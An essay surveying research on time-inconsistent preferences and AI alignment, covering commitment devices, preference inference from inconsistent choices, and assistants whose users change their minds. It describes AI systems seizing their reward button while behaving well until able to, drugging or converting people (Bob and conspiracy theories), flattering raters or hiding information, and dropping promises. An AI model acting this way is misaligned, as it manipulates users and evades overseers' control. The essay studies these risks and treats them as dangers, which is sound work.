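| Who moves first? | The earlier self | The builder, who can also wait or decide not to build |
| Can the later party reward or punish the earlier one? | No, because the earlier self has gone | Yes, while both exist |
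| What do they share? | Most memories and concerns | Whatever the builder manages to put in |
| Can the earlier party shape the later one's values? | Slowly, through habits and company | Directly, but imprecisely |
| Does the later party know more? | Usually a little more | Possibly far more |
| Is the change gradual? | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Does the later party have a claim of its own? | On most views, yes | It depends on whether the agent has interests |

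The second row has the widest consequences. In Lattimore and Hutter's three-date game, the second self gains 3 units by breaking a promise to hold out, and by then the first self can't respond. If they were two people who expected to deal with each other again, the first could refuse the next deal, so the promise would be credible if that deal were worth more than 3 units to the second.

A later self can break a promise to an earlier one, but it can't deceive or drug it, because the two never exist at the same time. A later agent that exists alongside the earlier one can do both. Demski and Garrabrant describe a system that gets a reward whenever its programmers press a button, and so has a motive to seize the button. It may behave well until it can. Another system, built to satisfy human preferences, might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

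Shared concerns make it much easier to delegate to a later self. Monday's self and Tuesday's self disagree only about how much a day's delay matters, so a person can leave a vague note about sorting out the pension and expect the later self to understand it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that we plan our route through a new city but not our steps. Leaving the steps to a later self is reasonable when that self wants to reach the same place.

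Even a well-meaning successor may struggle if it knows far more than its predecessor. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's task to helping a toddler get what it wants. The toddler's wishes may be inconsistent or based on a nonsensical picture of the world, and you could make it seem to want almost anything by choosing which questions to ask. An adult who tries to honour a plan made at the age of six has a mild version of this problem.

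Gradual change can still end badly. In the example of Gandhi and the pills, each step looked acceptable to the person taking it. Lattimore and Hutter's agent lost almost everything even though neighbouring selves differed by only 0.01. Slow change helps only if somebody notices it in time and can stop it. Hanson doubts that speed matters when measured by the clock rather than by how much the creatures concerned experience. But if an AI system went through a thousand years' worth of events in one year, the people around it would still have only a year to react.

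Viganò argued that a person's later self has as good a claim as the present one to live by its own principles, but it is hard to assess whether a machine has such a claim. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind, but they doubt that a superintelligent AI would necessarily be conscious. Even if it were conscious, choosing its values would not necessarily wrong it. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who follows moral rules, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never exists. He adds that present methods of training AI don't create a mind from scratch, and so raise more serious worries about brainwashing.

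### Which remedies carry over

A person can bind their later self because that self is about as clever as the one who designed the constraint, and the enforcer, such as a bank or Ulysses's crew, is stronger than both. Someone binding a much more capable agent has to anticipate options that only the agent can find. The constraint may still hold for a while, but its designer can't be as confident in it as someone binding their later self.

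A builder who uses incentives starts with an advantage over a past self, who can only leave a fixed contract. When the savers in John's study chose penalties that were too small, the selves who had chosen them could no longer raise them. A builder who is still present can adjust the reward later. Hanson relies on something like this when he suggests that people might influence AI systems over a long period by choosing which behaviour to reward. Adjusting the reward stops working once the agent can take the reward for itself or no longer needs anything from the builder.

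It is possible to shape the values of both a future self and another agent, but the results are hard to check. Strotz distinguished between an upbringing that changes a child's tastes and one that only teaches the child to act consistently. The second kind fails whenever the original tastes take over. Similarly, a builder who sees an agent behave well during training can't be sure whether the training changed the agent's values or only its behaviour.

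In the discussion of Hanson's post, Falk Lieder argues that we can foresee some of these failures. Animals recognise good food by a few features, so it was predictable that they would like new things with the same features, such as ice cream. Erich Grunewald counters that nobody could have predicted chess, poetry or monasticism from natural selection. Another participant quotes Maarten Boudry, who compares AI developers to dog breeders. Breeders get friendly dogs by deciding which ones reproduce, and developers similarly decide which systems to release, though the comparison holds only while they keep that control.

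Persuasion has different limits in the two cases. Someone who writes a letter to their later self can't answer objections, but the reader shares most of their concerns. A builder can argue with an AI system directly, but if the system has different ultimate goals, good arguments may only teach it better ways to pursue them, and it may argue better than the builder. Lantz paraphrases Hanson as thinking that argument does fairly little to change values, even among people.

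Choosing a trustworthy successor is mostly a remedy for people who build agents and for agents that can rewrite themselves. A person can choose a job or friends but can't directly choose a later self. Everitt and colleagues' theorems show how well the remedy works when the agent can foresee what each candidate successor would do. When it can't, the Löbian obstacle is one of the difficulties.

A builder may also choose a safe agent that later chooses an unsafe one. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a design called a quantilizer, which avoids extreme actions. It starts from a range of actions that people trust on average, ranks them by how good they look, and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the average error in the trusted range is at most c, the agent overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. When c is 0.1, this limit is 1 for the top tenth and 10 for the top hundredth. But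 a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve this caution when it improves itself or builds something else.

### How much the analogy explains

The best argument for the analogy, suggested by the quantilizer, is that any agent that lasts has later selves, so a builder who wants an agent to stay trustworthy must also align its present self with its future ones. A commenter on Hanson's conversation with Grace similarly argues that even if people succeeded in aligning the first AI systems, values could still drift afterwards.

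In Phelps and Pollak's model, each generation cares about its descendants, but the generations can still reach an outcome that all of them would exchange for another. A series of AI systems could fail in the same way, even if each were fairly well disposed towards the one before it and the one after it.

The analogy is most misleading about how badly alignment could fail. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a sophisticated agent with β = 0.75 finishes a task at a total cost at most a third above the minimum. The proof assumes that every later self wants to finish and counts the same costs, though each exaggerates the cost of its own next step. The bound doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't care whether the task gets done, or that would rather use the materials for something else.

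The experiments on locked savings accounts provide little evidence about whether people could control an agent with different goals. The savers and their later selves disagreed about when to spend the money, but they both wanted the saver to have it.

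## 2015–2026: Serving a person whose preferences conflict over time

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Unlike the banks in the Philippines, which only had to enforce terms their clients had signed, Alice's assistant has to decide which instruction to follow. It may also be able to talk her out of either wish.

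To serve Alice well, the assistant has to work out what she wants at different times, and then choose between those wants when they conflict.

### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Programs that learn people's preferences from their behaviour usually assume that people choose what they like best, apart from random mistakes. Such a program would infer that someone who smokes every day wants to smoke, even if they wish they could quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that also allows for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs.

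In their main example, a walker can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two identical donut shops. One donut shop is slightly closer to where she starts, and the shortest route to the café passes the other. Suppose a donut gives her 10 units of utility at once and takes away 8 one step later, while the café gives her 7. She weights a gain or loss t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value outside the donut shop on the route |
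|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 0.67 | – |
| Donut shop on the route | 5 | 0.52 | 6 |
| Café by the short route | 8 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Café by a longer route | 9 | 0.70 | – |

A naive walker sets out for the café by the short route and ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated walker foresees this and takes the longer route. If the longer route took ten steps, it would be worth only 0.64 to her, and she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

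The two walkers in the program differ only in how they predict their later choices. The naive walker measures delays from today, while the sophisticated walker measures them from the moment of each choice.

To infer preferences from a path, the program calculates how likely each of many possible walkers would be to take it. These walkers differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and how erratically they choose. Suppose the walker passes up the nearer donut shop, heads for the café and stops at the other donut shop. If she had planned well, she would have gone to the nearer shop for a donut or reached the café, whichever she wanted. If she knows the area, the program infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more than 6 units in the example, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 24, or she would have walked past the donuts.

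The program can also infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. In one test, a walker ate donuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the third trip only as a random mistake.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw a walker go to the café twice and then take one of the two paths above, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who saw no such history and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency. For example, the walker might have headed for a noodle shop without knowing it was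 closed. In a third experiment, 54 per cent of 50 people thought the walker who had eaten donuts twice preferred the café, which is too close to half to show much.

These experiments test whether the program explains behaviour the way people do, but people's explanations may be wrong. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

More observations wouldn't solve the problem completely. Someone who wants certain things and always chooses the best way to get them behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it, so we can't tell them apart from any record of their choices. We rule out the second person because we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behaviour.

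If we ask the smoker what he wants, and he says he wants to quit but lights another cigarette, we have to decide whether to trust his words or his actions. A similar choice is built into the program, which treats the undiscounted value of a meal as the walker's real preference. This favours the self that sees both meals from a distance.

### Helping someone who disagrees with herself

Aligning an AI system with a person usually means getting it to do what the person wants. *The self-unalignment problem*, an online essay, points out that people often aren't aligned with themselves by this definition. It models a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, plus a process that turns the parts' wishes into actions. An assistant could serve the result of that process or the parts themselves.

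If an assistant serves the result of a conflict between a person's preferences, it may neglect the parts of the person that lose out, or change the person so that the result is easier to satisfy. For example, someone who asks for help to be more productive at work also cares about friends, family, sport and art. A clever assistant might notice that she would work more if she stopped caring about them.

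An assistant that serves a person's conflicting parts may override what the person decided. In one essay's example, you ask an assistant to choose a holiday for you and your partner. It simulates years of your inner dialogue, concludes that you secretly want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to start a fight.

In a third approach, the assistant learns a model of the whole person, including how they settle their conflicts, and then works out what they would want if they could think for longer. But some values may be easier to compute than others and so gain influence as the thinking continues. Asking the person which of their wishes they want to act on may not resolve the conflict, since these higher-order wishes can conflict too.

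Hyperbolic discounting provides a simple example of the problem. On Monday, the agent wants to wait for the later reward of 30, but on Tuesday it decides to take the earlier reward of 16. An assistant that follows the agent's decisions helps it take the 16. But the two selves prefer different options, so an assistant that serves both needs some way to weigh their preferences, such as Pettigrew's average.

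### When the helper can change the preferences

Pettigrew's average can reward an assistant for producing a self that is easy to please. To study this danger, Carroll and colleagues model a person and an AI system that interact over a series of steps. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes whatever affects their judgments, such as values, beliefs and moods. The AI's action a can change both s and θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state.

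A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best according to every reward function the person might come to have. For example, suppose an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which would return him to his natural state.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
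| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans for three steps. Its best plan depends on whose judgement it uses.

| Who judges each step | Do nothing throughout | Show theories throughout | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | 100 | Converts him |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Converts him |
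| A version of Bob chosen as the best judge | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

Using the final Bob's judgement gives the system the most freedom to manipulate him. The system would convert him even if it planned only one step ahead, because the converted Bob would score the conversion at 100. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive when developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, because a chatbot can improve its rating by flattering the person or hiding information.

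Scoring each step by Bob's judgement at the time resembles the aim of a recommendation system that counts clicks as they happen. Converting Bob loses 100 at first but gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which an AI can change a person once and irreversibly. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without it.

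Using the initial Bob's judgement is less safe than it looks. If he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back whenever he starts to doubt. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores every step at −10.

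The fourth approach uses the judgement of one chosen self, perhaps Bob as he would be if he knew more and thought more clearly. But someone has to choose that self, and nobody can observe this ideal Bob or ask him questions. If the system chose the Derek who wants to be a poet, it would also make him miserable.

Carroll and colleagues consider four more rules, most of which try to limit the AI's influence. The system could judge each step by the preferences the person would have had without it, but then it would not try to help people develop better ones. It could be forbidden to change those preferences at all, which in most of their examples leaves it doing nothing. It could look only one step ahead, but it might then show people clickbait, which pleases them now and makes them distrust the system later. Finally, it could act only if every self the person might become would find the system's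 plan at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but again the system does nothing.

The example of Diana shows why no rule of this kind works in every case. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has some energy, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to do the same whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat them alike.

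One might object that the model leaves out important facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information would help, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant. They are still cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

### Guiding how preferences develop

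Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They object that the rule requiring every possible self's approval would often recommend doing nothing. In their model, the system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints.

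- It should not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values. For example, someone might work longer hours to support their family and end up neglecting them.
- The person should not strongly regret the result when looking back at the end.
- The system should limit how far and how fast it changes the person's preferences, compared with some baseline.
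- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The constraint on beliefs separates Bob from Diana if Bob's theories are false and exercise does give Diana energy. The constraint on regret is weaker, because a converted Bob would look back with approval. The limit on influence has to prevent such conversions, but it may also prevent welcome changes. Kanwal and Tran sum the difference from the baseline over every step, so a shift of 0.1 that lasts for 100 steps uses as much of the allowance as a shift of 10 that lasts for one. A tutor that gave a pupil a lasting love of mathematics could eventually use up any fixed allowance.

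Much therefore depends on the baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor, who might have had the same effect. They admit that a baseline of no intervention fails for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. Their proposal helps organise the problem but leaves much of it unsolved, because they don't settle how to measure most of these quantities or which changes count as improvements.

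### Deciding which self an agent serves

Schrage thinks an agent normally sides with whichever self is giving it instructions. He imagines a chief financial officer who works through seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight, approves most of them and goes to bed. The agents did what she told them, but her exhausted self made decisions that her rested self might have wanted to examine.

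Schrage proposes that people write a charter for their agents, setting out what the agents may do and when they should question an instruction. Suppose the officer's charter says that her agent must flag any supplier contract that renews at an increase of more than 5 per cent. At eleven at night, she tells it to let one through anyway. In Schrage's account, the agent records the conflict for her to resolve, without complying or refusing. This may work if the decision can wait until morning, but if the contract expires at midnight, doing nothing also favours one of her selves.

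For important tasks, he suggests that the agent do the work but withhold the result until the person revises the request. The revision must change an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the standard for success. The requirement might make a tired person think, but she could also invent a new assumption or ask another AI to write one.

Schrage argues that the charter's authority over later instructions should depend on whether the person wrote it after reflection, away from temptation and with a willingness to be judged by the results. Like Elster's preference for the self that plans ahead, this standard would give authority to a careful charter that a person with anorexia wrote to keep herself from eating.

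Schrage expects people who let agents decide for them to become more productive and satisfied, but to lose some of their ability to revise their commitments. He suggests measuring this by how often people change an agent's recommendations and how far their actions depart from their plans. He concedes that a high rate of agreement could mean either that the agent is good or that the person is inattentive. He presents no test of his approach, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls theoretical in its summary of the paper.

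### Assistants as commitment devices

Existing tests cover only parts of what Alice's assistant would have to do. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) presents an AI assistant meant to help people keep to their intentions when using digital devices. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) models a helper who removes distractions or adds shortcuts so that a present-biased agent finishes a task. It assumes the helper is right to want the task finished.

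*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots helped people write better plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", but people in the control group were more committed to their goals. The researchers suggest that people may have realized, while working out the details, that some goals didn't suit them, in which case weaker commitment could be a good thing. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a better plan will bind a later self more firmly.

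An assistant also has to remember what it promised. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in group chats. When the models had no policy to follow, Llama dropped a promise in 64 per cent of runs even though nobody had cancelled it, compared with 36 per cent for gpt-6-luna and 8 per cent for two smaller models. Some models also dropped promises at the request of someone who had no right to cancel them. Checking who has that right helps when several people are involved, but Alice both gave the original instruction and is now cancelling it.

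Researchers disagree about what a good assistant should do when preferences change. A benchmark in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives a simulated user a long-term goal and a conflicting immediate preference, such as avoiding injury and wanting extreme workouts, and assigns the AI the long-term goal. *HorizonBench* (2026) instead tests whether a model can detect that an event in someone's life has changed their preferences before they say so. An assistant could do well on both by distinguishing passing temptations from lasting changes, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem.

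*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) suggests that current models serve people's immediate preferences but may not serve their long-term goals, such as learning to reason for themselves.

### The objection from paternalism

If the assistant refuses to order Alice's fast food, it seems to treat her like a child. Carroll and colleagues raise this worry about Diana too, since she may be right that she needs a rest.

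One reply is that the assistant isn't imposing anyone else's judgement, because Alice asked it to refuse. This makes her case different from Diana's, but people can normally withdraw their own instructions, and Alice now has. Another, which Schrage would give, is that no default is neutral, since an assistant that always follows the latest instruction sides with the hungry Alice.

That is true, but there are good reasons to favour the latest instruction. The present Alice has to live with a refusal, and she can tell the assistant if it has misunderstood her, which her earlier self can't. The company running the assistant may also have its own reasons for preferring one Alice to the other. People also seem to want the final say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which surveyed people about 45 everyday and work situations, found that they were often happy for AI to do much of a task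 if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

People may stop using a strict assistant. *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents software for limiting time online, notes that stronger enforcement generally reduces screen time more but often frustrates people into abandoning the tool. By contrast, users can easily ignore the limits in Apple's Screen Time.

A delay might serve both selves. Suppose the assistant lets Alice cancel any rule, but the cancellation takes effect a day later. If she is only hungry, cancelling won't get her the meal in front of her, and she may still want the rule for future meals. Likewise, the hyperbolic agent would take the 16 on Tuesday but would still want its future self to wait when the same choice came up a week later, so it would keep the rule. If Alice has really stopped caring about her diet, she cancels the rule and waits a day.

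The delay does Alice little harm, but it could seriously harm the person with anorexia if her assistant made her hungry self wait. So the assistant still needs some view of which requests it should never delay. It would also have to avoid trying to persuade Alice during the wait, because a day of arguing for her diet might change the preference that the delay was meant to reveal.
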